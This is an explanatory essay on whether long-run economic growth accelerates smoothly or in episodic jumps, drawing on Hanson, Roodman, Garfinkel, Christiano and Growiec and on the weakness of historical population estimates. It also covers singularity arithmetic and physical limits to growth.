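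Hanson's forecasts changed considerably as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the main paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In the May 2000 text, he wrote that the world economy would "likely" see a dramatic change within a century, but in the version that Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes, he wrote only that it "could", and gave a doubling time of two weeks or less. Karnofsky sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in timing or speed, but he thinks the extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do.

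Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, gave a more precise estimate. He predicted that the next growth mode would have a doubling time of 7 to 16 days and would begin within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy. Seven more would bring the industrial mode to about sixteen doublings, the number he counts for animal brains. He equated the seven doublings with 70 years, but at 23 years each they would take about 160.

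He also described what the transition might look like if it were as gradual as the one to industry. In this scenario, growth rises from 6% in 2040 to a noticeably different 8% in 2042, then to 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Anyone who waited for growth statistics to confirm the change would have very little time to respond.

Hal Finney, who forwarded the essay to a mailing list, noticed a conflict with Hanson's other work. Hanson had argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even widely useful technologies such as the computer, which makes it hard to see how one technology could transform growth in five years. In the 2004 essay, Hanson answers that machines able to do almost every human job would be different, because their numbers could grow as fast as the economy needed.

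In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked to prehistory for support for his model. Many archaeologists had believed that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would be a revolution that his model lacks. He welcomed evidence that complex behaviour and settled life developed gradually. But he also said his model has growth accelerating smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was established. In his CES fit, growth does not reach even twice the foraging rate until about 8000 BCE. Slow development over tens of thousands of years fits the smooth model at least as well as it fits his.

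### Phase transitions, S-curves and ceilings

The episodic model does not require growth within each era to be exponential. In an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel describes the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition, a relatively brief change from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one. On this view, the change happened because some barrier disappeared, the economy reached a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began. It can be the only such transition or one of several, depending on whether other barriers remain.

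He says most prominent economic historians hold some version of this view, and gives several reasons for it. One is that the Industrial Revolution was local. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology, made little progress. If more people meant more ideas, China should have had the advantage. A smooth model of the whole world can still be right about total growth, but it does not explain why industry began in Britain.

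Another reason is that institutions can hold growth back for decades. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, although the countries were otherwise alike in many ways. Every country before 1800 may have faced such barriers.

Energy may have been one of the limits on growth. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water power was available only where the wind blew or the water ran. This made it very hard to raise energy per person above a certain level, however many ideas people had.

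Garfinkel also cites Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which expanding trade raised wages and so gave employers a reason to invent labour-saving machines. Cheap coal made the machines worth running, and widespread literacy helped people develop them. Trade had started the growth, and invention then began to sustain it.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepted that farming could have caused a real break. Total food is what people find plus what they farm, so growth changes once the farmed part becomes large. He was less convinced about industry. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between industrial and earlier economies, including energy, education, law and attitudes to progress. Christiano argued that their combined effect would be gradual unless something made them all change together.

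Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries and that historians see causal links between them, though he admitted that the explanations are never entirely satisfying. The timing is another difficulty, because growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, and Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. He attributes much of the earlier rise to trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes. Christiano answered that forecasters mostly want to know about this earlier acceleration. If it had separate causes, the phase transition explains only part of the speed-up.

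Garfinkel mentions a different possibility, in which growth within each era follows an S-curve, rising after a breakthrough and slowing as the possibilities run out, until the next breakthrough. The economic historian Anton Howes gave the example of the tractor. The first farms to adopt it gain the most, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm that wants one has one. On this view, steady growth is a long series of such improvements and depends on new ones arriving quickly enough. The slowdown since the 1960s fits this view easily. It could mean that another breakthrough is due, or that most of the great inventions have already been made and growth will fall towards zero.

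Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to smooth acceleration is that growth in each era followed no simple pattern, but conditions at the time set a rough limit on how fast it could be. Among foragers, for example, human evolution and changes in climate may explain most of the variation in population. On this view, average growth in past eras is little help in predicting future growth. A forecaster has to identify what limits growth today and ask whether anything is about to remove that limit.

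### Growth theories of the Industrial Revolution

Most of the formal models of the Industrial Revolution that Roodman reviews have two production technologies. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's "Malthus to Solow", the old technology needs land as well as labour and capital, while the new one needs only labour and capital. Productivity in both improves at rates set outside the model.

At first the new technology is too unproductive to be worth using, and incomes stay near subsistence for the reasons Kremer gave. Steady progress eventually makes the technology profitable, and firms begin to switch to it. Land then matters less and less, and incomes start to grow. Steady progress can therefore cause a jump in growth without a sudden invention.

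Oded Galor and David Weil's theory relies less on outside causes to explain the process. A growing population slowly speeds up technological progress, as in Kremer's model. Once progress is fast enough, education becomes more valuable, so parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better. Educated people then speed up progress further, while the fall in births allows incomes to rise. Devpolicy's *Explaining growth from the dawn of humanity* (2022), a review of Galor's book for general readers, describes the achievement as combining two phases of growth that economists had studied in separate models.

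Galor and Weil's theory weakens the contrast between the smooth and episodic models, because it allows a gradual build-up that hardly shows in the growth figures to end in an abrupt change of regime. The theory ends with modern sustained growth and gives no reason to expect growth to speed up again.

### The search for a theory of repeated jumps

In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained more generally that he had seen no compact theory of episodic growth, meaning a few differential equations whose solutions produce one episode after another. Hanson's fitted curve gives output as a function of the date, whereas a theory should predict how the economy will change from its current state. Taken literally, the sum of exponentials implies that a tiny industrial component of the economy was already growing among our ancestors two million years ago.

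Hanson's suggestion that each mode needs an economy of a certain size makes growth depend on the economy's present state. But someone still has to specify the sizes and growth rates, so the suggestion describes the steps without explaining them.

Day and Walter gave a more developed answer long before Roodman's comment. *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* models how population, technology and social infrastructure interact. Economies in the model can switch from one phase to another or collapse, and Day and Walter calculate the probabilities of different sequences. Multi-phase growth is therefore mathematically possible, including setbacks that Hanson's curve rules out. The model is less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows the properties of a phase that has not yet been observed.

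The economist Jakub Growiec offers the best reply, because a single equation covers several eras. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that all production needs physical action and instructions. They call the first hardware, which includes muscles and machines, and the second software, which includes human thought and computer programs. Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, writes the relationship as

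Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The first term in F is hardware, where N is population, ζ is physical labour per person, and K is the stock of machines. The second term is software, where A is the level of technology, h is human skill, χ is the share of machines that are programmable, and ψ converts the computing capacity of those machines into software.

- **Before industry**, K is close to zero. Muscle power is scarce, and output is roughly proportional to population.
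- **In the industrial era**, machines replace muscles, so human thought becomes the scarce input. Growth comes mainly from technology that makes thinking more productive.
- **In a fully automated digital era**, software replaces human thought as well. Output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, which can be used to make more machines.

Growth therefore jumps when people find a substitute for whatever is scarce. Growiec and colleagues expect full automation to speed up growth by an order of magnitude, which would raise it from today's 3% to about 30%.

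The equation addresses part of Roodman's complaint by explaining why growth should change once powered machines or computers exist, but it takes their arrival, when K or χ rises above zero, as given. The last stage also requires software to be a good substitute for human thought. Full automation needs an elasticity of substitution between the two above 1, but in Growiec's calibration to American data for 1968 to 2019 it is only 0.36. At any value below 1, the scarcer of the two holds production back.

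The theory also doesn't settle how many jumps there have been. Growiec (2022) divides history into five eras, which in *Accelerating Economic Growth* begin with the cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital revolutions. In *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, he compares the digital era with only three earlier ones. Hanson treats computers as part of the industrial era, while Growiec and colleagues consider them the start of a new era, with AI as its second wave. Extrapolations based on the intervals between jumps will therefore depend on which list is used.

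Growiec and colleagues also report that data volume, processing power and bandwidth double every two or three years. By Hanson's reasoning, a fast-growing part of the economy like this could be an early form of the next mode. If it came to dominate the economy while still growing at its present rate, the economy would grow by 26% to 41% a year. That is close to the threshold for explosive growth but far slower than a doubling every two weeks.

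### Falling population and the next mode

Hanson's recent forecasts add a serious obstacle. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects population to peak in about thirty years and then decline. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would almost stop until well after fertility recovered, plausibly many centuries later. Human-level AI could prevent this if it became cheap enough before the decline went too far.

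To estimate how much innovation remains, Hanson assumes that the economy grows with doubling time D until the switch, then shrinks forever with halving time H. The shrinking economy's total future output is finite. An economy that continued to grow would produce the same total in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, T is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the switch gives about 73 years' worth of innovation at the usual pace, or as much as continued growth would have brought by 2097. A halving time of 30 years gives 58 years' worth, and one of 120 years gives 92.

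Seventy-three years is only about three doublings. Hanson's 2004 forecast allowed for up to seven, so innovation could run out before the next mode began. A shrinking economy would also move away from any minimum size that a new mode requires.

Hanson now considers this the likely outcome. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that his default expectation used to be rapid growth in an integrated world, but is now several centuries of economic decline, beginning in about 40 years. World population would recover only as insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, grew as a share of the total.

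The next growth mode therefore depends on whether machines can replace human workers before the number of workers falls too far. Hanson thought developing human-level AI in time would be "quite a challenge". Counting back 73 years from 2097 dates that judgement to about 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI.

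## When a sequence of jumps also leads to a singularity

Hanson extrapolated to only one further growth mode. In his 2000 paper, he called it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series of ever faster modes "leading to infinite world product in finite time". But his statistical method gives no reason for the series to end, because it treats every jump as a new draw from the same distribution. Roodman points out that a cascade of such jumps would produce a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

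The word "singularity" can mislead here. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced a revision of the paper and wrote that he basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. The abstract he posted with the announcement describes a single dramatic jump, but output becomes infinite by a particular date only if the jumps continue.

### Adding up the modes

Suppose that every mode lasts n doublings and grows r times as fast as the one before. If the first mode has a doubling time of D, it lasts nD years. The next lasts nD/r, the one after that nD/r², and so on. These durations form a geometric series, and for any r above 1 the sum is finite:

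total time = nD / (1 − 1/r)

Output grows by a factor of 2^n in every mode, so it becomes infinite once infinitely many modes have passed.

The superexponential economy in the earlier table, which becomes infinite in year 80, is the case with n = 1 and r = 2.

Hanson's preferred fit gives an r of about 150, an n of about 8, and a doubling time of about 2.2 weeks for the next mode. If the pattern continues, later modes will be very short.

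| Mode | Doubling time | Length of mode |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2.2 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Second | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Third | 59 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Fourth | 0.4 seconds | 3 seconds |
| All later modes together | | 0.02 seconds |

The next mode takes about 18 weeks, and all later modes together take less than a day. Almost all the time before the singularity therefore passes before the next jump.

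Gradual transitions would lengthen this schedule, but it would still be finite, because the transitions shorten by the same factor as the doubling times and so also form a geometric series. With the value of *a* that Hanson estimated for industry, the transition to the next mode would take nearly three years and the one after that about a week.

### The matching scale exponent

A regular sequence of jumps is a stepped version of the smooth model. Over one full step, output grows by a factor of 2^n and the growth rate by a factor of r. In the smooth model, g = sY^B, the same increase in output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(nB). The two agree if 2^(nB) = r, which gives

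B = log r / (n log 2)

The table applies this formula to Hanson's two economic jumps. The last three rows use different doubling times for industry.

| Jump | Doublings in the old mode | Speedup | Matching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 8.9 | about 250 | 0.89 |
| Farming to industry, fitted 6.3 years | 7.6 | about 145 | 0.94 |
| Farming to industry, observed 15 years | 7.6 | about 60 | 0.78 |
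| Farming to industry, present 23 years | 7.6 | about 40 | 0.70 |

Hanson's fitted figures thus correspond to a B of about 0.9, while observed growth rates give between 0.7 and 0.8 for the later jump. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson says that each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor. If "a few hundred" means 300, B is 0.8.

All these values are above Roodman's 0.55, which with eight doublings per mode implies a speedup of only 21. Part of the gap may come from how long the industrial mode has lasted. In Hanson's fit, output doubled at least 25.7 times between the start of foraging and 2000, while the doubling time halved about 13.9 times, from 224,000 years to 15. Dividing the halvings by the doublings gives a B of at most 0.54. This is low because the period covers three modes but only two jumps. Roodman used different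 data and a different method, so the close agreement is partly luck. But a smooth curve fitted to a stepped history will generally have a lower B the longer the latest mode has run.

Two models with the same B can give very different dates. For an economy growing at 3% a year, with n = 8 and r = 150, the smooth model with the matching B reaches infinity in 37 years. The stepped model takes about 186 years if the present mode has just begun, but 15 months if it is about to end.

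### What the result depends on

The argument assumes that jumps keep coming, that each mode lasts a bounded number of doublings, and that the speedup factor does not shrink towards 1. If any one of these assumptions fails, the singularity can disappear.

If the next mode is the last one, growth stays exponential from then on, and output is finite at every date.

Modes could also last for more and more doublings. Suppose the next three modes last 8, 1,200 and 180,000 doublings, and the number keeps growing 150-fold with each mode. The extra doublings exactly offset the faster growth, so every mode takes 18 weeks and infinitely many modes take forever. If the number of doublings grew by a smaller factor each time, such as 2, the total time would still be finite.

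Suppose each mode lasts one doubling, and the doublings take 40 years, then 40/2, 40/3, 40/4 and so on. The speedup factor shrinks from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 and so on, approaching 1. Growth eventually exceeds any given rate, but the doubling times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Lee's equations, described earlier, produce this kind of growth. Here too, whether there is a singularity depends on how quickly the speedup shrinks. If the doublings take 40 years, then 40/4, 40/9, 40/16 and so on, the speedup factor also approaches 1, but output becomes infinite after 66 years.

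The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this middle class of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, is important and neglected. He finds that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI can produce a singularity only if the time each cycle takes rapidly approaches zero.

Only two economic jumps have been completed, too few to establish any of the three assumptions. Using the observed doubling time, Hanson puts industry's speedup over farming at about 60, compared with 250 for farming over foraging. A forecaster who used that figure could reasonably conclude that speedups are shrinking. If their logarithms kept falling by the same proportion, the next three speedups would be about 21, 10 and 5. The doubling time would then never fall below about 48 minutes, and there would be no singularity. But the two past speedups are no better evidence for this trend than for a constant speedup.

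Longer lists of jumps exist, but they depend on what their compilers count as a jump. The physicist Alexander Panov listed twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the last, and the resulting geometric series ends in 2004, as Korotayev recounts in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Alexey Fomin calculated that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 per phase in the human part of the list. Since this is close to the factor by which the phases shorten, the matching B is about 1, as in von Foerster's equation.

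Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to Panov's list and another to a list by Theodore Modis, who had used entirely different sources. The curves reach infinity in 2027 and 2029, respectively. He takes the closeness of these dates as evidence of a real pattern, despite many complaints about the choice and dating of events. However, Panov and Modis may have divided recent history more finely simply because they knew more about it. Any list whose events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the present will produce a hyperbola that reaches infinity near the present.

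### Cycles that come ever faster

Some models combine smooth acceleration with repeated surges. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted world population since the year 0 with a hyperbolic curve that has a wave around it. In simplified form,

population = (T − t)^(−z) × [b + c cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

Here T is the date of the singularity, and z sets how fast the curve rises. The cosine adds a wave of about 5% to 10%. The wave depends on the logarithm of the time left until T, so each cycle is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.8. The cycles converge on 2052, give or take ten years.

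With z at its estimated value of 1.35, population grows about fourfold in each cycle. That makes n about 2 and r about 2.8, so B is 0.74. Johansen and Sornette observe that Hanson's data also lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales against the time left until 2050, with his transitions as oscillations around it. On this view, the jumps are departures from an average path of smooth acceleration.

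Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter, but it gave the model three more parameters to fit to a short series. The estimates changed significantly when Johansen and Sornette dropped the data after 1970. A more elaborate version, which they fitted to the Dow Jones share index, projected that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

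They also had to explain why population growth had been slowing since 1970. They compared population growth to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. This makes the theory hard to test, since both continued acceleration and a slowdown decades before the predicted date would fit it.

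Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, give the surges a cause. In their model, a city of N people has resources of Y₀N^β, which it spends on supporting its residents and adding new ones. If each resident costs R a year to support and each new one costs E to add, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is above 1, resources per person rise with the size of the city, and a growing population becomes infinite in finite time. If we ignore the resources needed to support residents, this is the smooth model with B = β − 1. For American cities, Bettencourt and colleagues estimate β at 1.12 for wages and 1.27 for patents, so B would be between about 0.1 and 0.3.

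A real city would run short of resources before the singularity, then stagnate or collapse. A major innovation can prevent this by starting a new cycle with different parameter values, but the city then heads for another singularity. The time until the singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the city's population at the start of the cycle. It is about 50 years for a city of a million people, and if β is 1.2, each doubling of the population shortens it by 13%. Innovations therefore have to come at ever shorter intervals. New York's population history shows successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, separated by brief slowdowns, which fit a β of 1.09.

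Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the model to a whole civilisation. They argue that if β is between 1 and 2, the cycle lengths add up to infinity, so a civilisation could in theory last forever by innovating in time, but that if β is above 2, the sum is finite. The threshold of 2 is correct if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle instead multiplies the population by the same factor, the cycle lengths form a geometric series, and the sum is finite for any β above 1. For example, if β is 1.2, the first cycle lasts 50 years and the population doubles in every cycle, the total is about 390 years.

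However, the extension from cities to civilisations is doubtful. A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, objects that growth patterns in individual cities do not establish a pattern for civilisation as a whole. Bettencourt and colleagues also estimated β by comparing cities of different sizes at about the same time. Large cities may do well partly by attracting talented people from smaller ones, which the whole world cannot do.

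### Physical limits

Neither model can hold all the way to its singularity, but a physical limit may take effect only when the singularity is very close.

Energy supply, for example, could limit growth before the singularity. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people now use. If energy use rose in step with output and could not exceed that supply, output could double about 13 more times. In the smooth model with B = 0.55 and growth starting at 3%, output would reach this limit after about 60 years, five months before the singularity. In Hanson's sequence, output would double eight times in 18 weeks during the next growth mode, then five more times in about half a day during the mode after that.

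The speed of light sets another limit, because a signal needs at least 0.07 seconds to travel along the surface to the opposite side of the Earth. In the fifth mode of Hanson's sequence, output would double about 25 times before news of an invention could reach the other side. Even without an energy limit, a connected world economy could therefore go through at most about four more such modes.

Growth also takes place in finite steps, since people need time to build a factory or develop an idea. *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) treats innovation as the recombination of existing things. Its equations have singularities in continuous time but not when time moves in discrete steps. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) finds that innovation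 by combination leads to a singularity only under some conditions, which depend partly on how quickly old technologies fall out of use.

But finite steps may do little to restrain growth. Suppose the smooth model with B = 1 starts at 3% growth, but output changes only once a year. In year 33, when output in the continuous version becomes infinite, output in the yearly version has grown only 12-fold. By year 40 it has grown about a million-fold, and by year 41 about 37-billion-fold.

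A minimum doubling time would have a larger effect, because growth would become exponential once the doubling time reached that minimum. Growth could still be explosive if the minimum were 2.6 years or less, since 2.6 years is the doubling time at 30% growth a year. Hanson considers a "slow" next mode with a doubling time of two years, or 41% growth a year. Even if that mode lasted twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years, and he thinks the economy would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades after that.

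Limits could also stop the acceleration much earlier. With B = 0.55, growth passes 30% only when the economy is 66 times its present size, so a ceiling below that would rule out explosive growth. Korotayev thinks the slowdown has already begun and interprets the singularity date as a sign of a turning point. Bellina and colleagues reply that the equations contain no resource limits, so the singularity date gives practically no information about when such limits will take effect.

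## What the historical record can and cannot decide

Nobody has a reliable record of output since the beginning of farming, which would show whether growth accelerated throughout or only at a few turning points. Most figures from before 1500 are guesses, and many of the guesses in the best-known long-run series come from the same book.

### Guesses about ancient populations

As far as Garfinkel could establish for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Later figures are not much more reliable. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines the atlas by McEvedy and Jones that Kremer, Maddison and Roodman all relied on. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had no basis for calculating the Maghreb's population before the nineteenth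 century, but printed earlier figures anyway. Their estimates for Burma go back to 400 BCE, although the only numerical evidence they mention is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

Guinnane also inferred from the figures how McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps in the data. They gave 35% of countries the same population growth between 1 and 1000 CE, and they had England gaining exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century. They often started from the number of people they thought an economy of a given kind could support, so using their population figures to measure economies is partly circular.

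Using McEvedy and Jones's atlas to test whether early population growth was exponential is also partly circular. They believed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages, and they defended their low world total for 1 CE on the grounds that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted.

Errors in historical population estimates bias Kremer's regression of growth on population as well as adding noise to it. If a compiler puts population too high at one date, growth after that date looks too slow, which lowers the estimate of the scale exponent B.

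Other published population estimates mostly agree with the atlas, and Roodman notes that world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. But he also notes that authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so this agreement is weak support for the atlas. Maddison, for example, changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Income estimates agree less well. Maddison has income per person falling from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

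Hanson's estimate of early forager growth may rest on an arithmetic error. His figure of half a million people in 750,000 BCE comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area in that paper by its population density and got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. If the mistake is in the total, and the correct figure is 9.65 million, then population fell by more than half before farming began instead of growing steadily, as it does in Hanson's foraging mode.

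Roodman takes his error ranges from HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling. They are ±100% in 10,000 BCE, ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% since 2000. HYDE's compilers do not say how likely the true values are to fall within these ranges. The table applies the 1 CE range to the atlas's world totals but keeps the atlas's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 425 million for 1500.

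| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 0.024% | 0.154% |
| 170 million (the atlas) | 0.038% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 0.043% | 0.024% |

Growth after 1 CE could have been anywhere from just over half to more than six times as fast as before. If the total for 1 CE was 36% higher than the atlas's figure, growth did not accelerate.

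Roodman's estimate of B barely changed when he raised or lowered the ancient figures. But he changed them all in the same direction, and most of the acceleration in his data comes after 1500. His check therefore supports the average B over the whole period, but does not show that growth was already accelerating before industrialization.

### Growth before 1700

The centuries before 1700 matter most for telling the models apart, because everyone agrees that growth sped up afterwards. The smooth model implies that growth was already accelerating during the farming era, whereas Hanson's model implies that it was roughly steady once farming was established.

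Garfinkel fitted the smooth model's equation to population data up to 1700 and got an exponent with a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.5. In the atlas, world population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. With an exponent of 0.5, the growth rate would have risen twelvefold over that time, and with −0.2 it would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. The interval counts against the value of about 1 that von Foerster and Kremer found and fits poorly with Roodman's 0.56 for population, but it is too wide to distinguish a moderate acceleration from none.

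In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that much of the essay tests whether B is 1, when any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had used normally distributed errors instead of Roodman's treatment of shocks, and he gave his regression little weight because the data were so poor.

Christiano thought a regression on every interval was the wrong test because it is very sensitive to noise, and he preferred to compare average growth over long periods. Suppose output grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous 10,000 years. If population had grown by that factor, there would have been only about 13,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BCE, whereas the usual estimate is 4 million. Growth must therefore have been slower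 before 1 CE than after it.

Christiano also identified the weak point in this argument, which is that the calculation raises the later growth factor to a high power, so a small error in the population estimate for 1 CE has an enormous effect on the answer. The end date matters too, because growth had begun to speed up by 1700.

| Growth after 1 CE | Implied growth over the previous 10,000 years |
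|---|---|
| 5-fold by 1700 (Christiano's example) | 13,000-fold |
| 3.6-fold by 1700 (the atlas's population) | 1,800-fold |
| 2.5-fold by 1500 (the atlas's population) | 450-fold |
| 2-fold by 1500 (if the figure for 1 CE is too low) | 100-fold |

In the atlas, population grows about 43-fold over those 10,000 years. A 100-fold rise is within the range of error, since it only requires that the population in 10,000 BCE was less than half the atlas's figure. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too unreliable to use. He pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against the smooth model, which has trouble explaining how slowly the economy grew in those centuries.

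How much that loss matters depends on whether one measures time in doublings or in years. A commenter on the essay explained that if accelerations tend to come once every few doublings, a long stretch of early history with few doublings provides little evidence about them. If accelerations are equally likely in any year, every millennium counts equally. Christiano took the first view and estimated that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 made up about a third of the evidence relevant to choosing between the models. Garfinkel's regression was closer to the second view.

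Archaeology provides evidence about past populations that doesn't depend on the guesses. Researchers count the radiocarbon-dated remains from each period in a region, assuming that more people leave more remains. Garfinkel collected several such studies, which often show a burst of growth within a particular millennium. The researchers usually attribute the burst to the start of intensive agriculture. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay because it suggested that farming had caused a distinct acceleration in one region after another.

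Christiano doubted that the bursts were real breaks. Their dates differ from region to region, and he suspected that researchers had identified the start of intensive agriculture by looking for when population took off. Garfinkel could not rule this out. Both also worried that the amount of datable material changes when people adopt a different way of life, even if the population stays the same. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the models.

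Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel on the project, later tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data for a master's thesis. He found a few jumps, much stagnation and no clear long-term pattern until the past few hundred years. China's population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming arrived. Although Lintz warned that he had rushed parts of the work, his results are a problem for Kremer's account, in which a larger population should soon have produced faster growth. They are less of a problem for a smooth model of the whole world, since regional jumps at different dates can add up to a fairly smooth total.

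World population figures can also support a mixture of the two models. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then becomes superexponential and switches to a still faster pattern around 1693. The exponential stretch is weak evidence for a farming mode, because a compiler who filled the gap between two distant guesses by assuming a constant growth rate would have produced the same pattern.

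### The Industrial Revolution

The data improve after 1700, and the smooth model starts to fit less well. Roodman fitted his model to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 1700, then tested it against output in 1820. The p-value was about 0.1, meaning that under the model there was roughly a one-in-ten chance of a deviation at least that large.

The historical data depart from Roodman's model in runs. If the model is right, each observation should fall at a random percentile of the range predicted from the one before. Instead, the percentiles climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall at every data point from 1960 to 2019. Seven independent draws would come out in descending order about once in 5,000 tries, though the odds are less extreme given that the pattern was noticed after the fact. When Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, the pattern became more pronounced.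 He concluded that the accelerations may be best seen as episodic.

A jump could explain such a run, but shocks that last for a century, such as a long period of good institutions, would produce one too. Roodman's model leaves them out by treating each shock as independent of the last.

Britain has the best long record, and its transition took centuries. Christiano used estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, in which British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth was closer to 1% around 1781 and passed 3% later in the twentieth century.

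At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 115 years, nearly eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode. Recovery from the Black Death explains some of this growth, but Christiano noted that growth was fast even measured from the peak before the plague. Either Britain had begun to leave the farming mode by 1476, three centuries before factories, or growth in that mode was not steady.

Output can grow simply because there are more workers, so productivity is a better measure of technological progress. Productivity before industrialization is hard to infer from wages, because plagues raised wages by making workers scarce. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (*When Did Growth Begin?*, 2025) allow for this and find no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then rose by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

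England's shift from zero growth to 0.2% a year in 1600 looks like a break. World population was only about 50% larger in 1600 than in the thirteenth century. With a B of 0.55, that increase should have raised the growth rate by about a quarter, which is not enough to explain the shift. But the change in 1600 was small in absolute terms, and another came two centuries later, so England's record does not look much like a single leap from farming to industry either.

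Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the speed-up in output during the Industrial Revolution came from the falling importance of land, not from faster productivity growth. That supports theories like Hansen and Prescott's, in which growth jumps when firms switch to a technology that needs no land. It also means a jump in output does not require a jump in the rate of invention.

### Steady growth and the slowdown since 1960

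The most reliable data come from rich countries over the past two centuries, and they show little acceleration. Roodman reports that American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at a steady rate throughout, growth in total output fell from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year as the economy became much larger, contrary to models in which growth rises with the size of the economy.

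Roodman asks why growth should be so steady. The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible source of constant economic growth, but American population growth fell fourfold without slowing the rise in incomes. Roodman knows of no simple theory that explains the steadiness, so he does not rule out that it is a temporary departure from an accelerating trend or the start of a decline. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating steady growth, but it is not evidence for acceleration.

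Christiano thought writers make growth look steadier than it was by choosing the United States, which spent the nineteenth century catching up and expanding into new territory. Britain was nearer the technological frontier. Its income per person, at constant prices, rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000. Annual growth doubled, from about 0.8% in the nineteenth century to 1.6% in the twentieth. He conceded that a smooth model would have predicted a quadrupling, and that the lack of acceleration since 1960 is more surprising.

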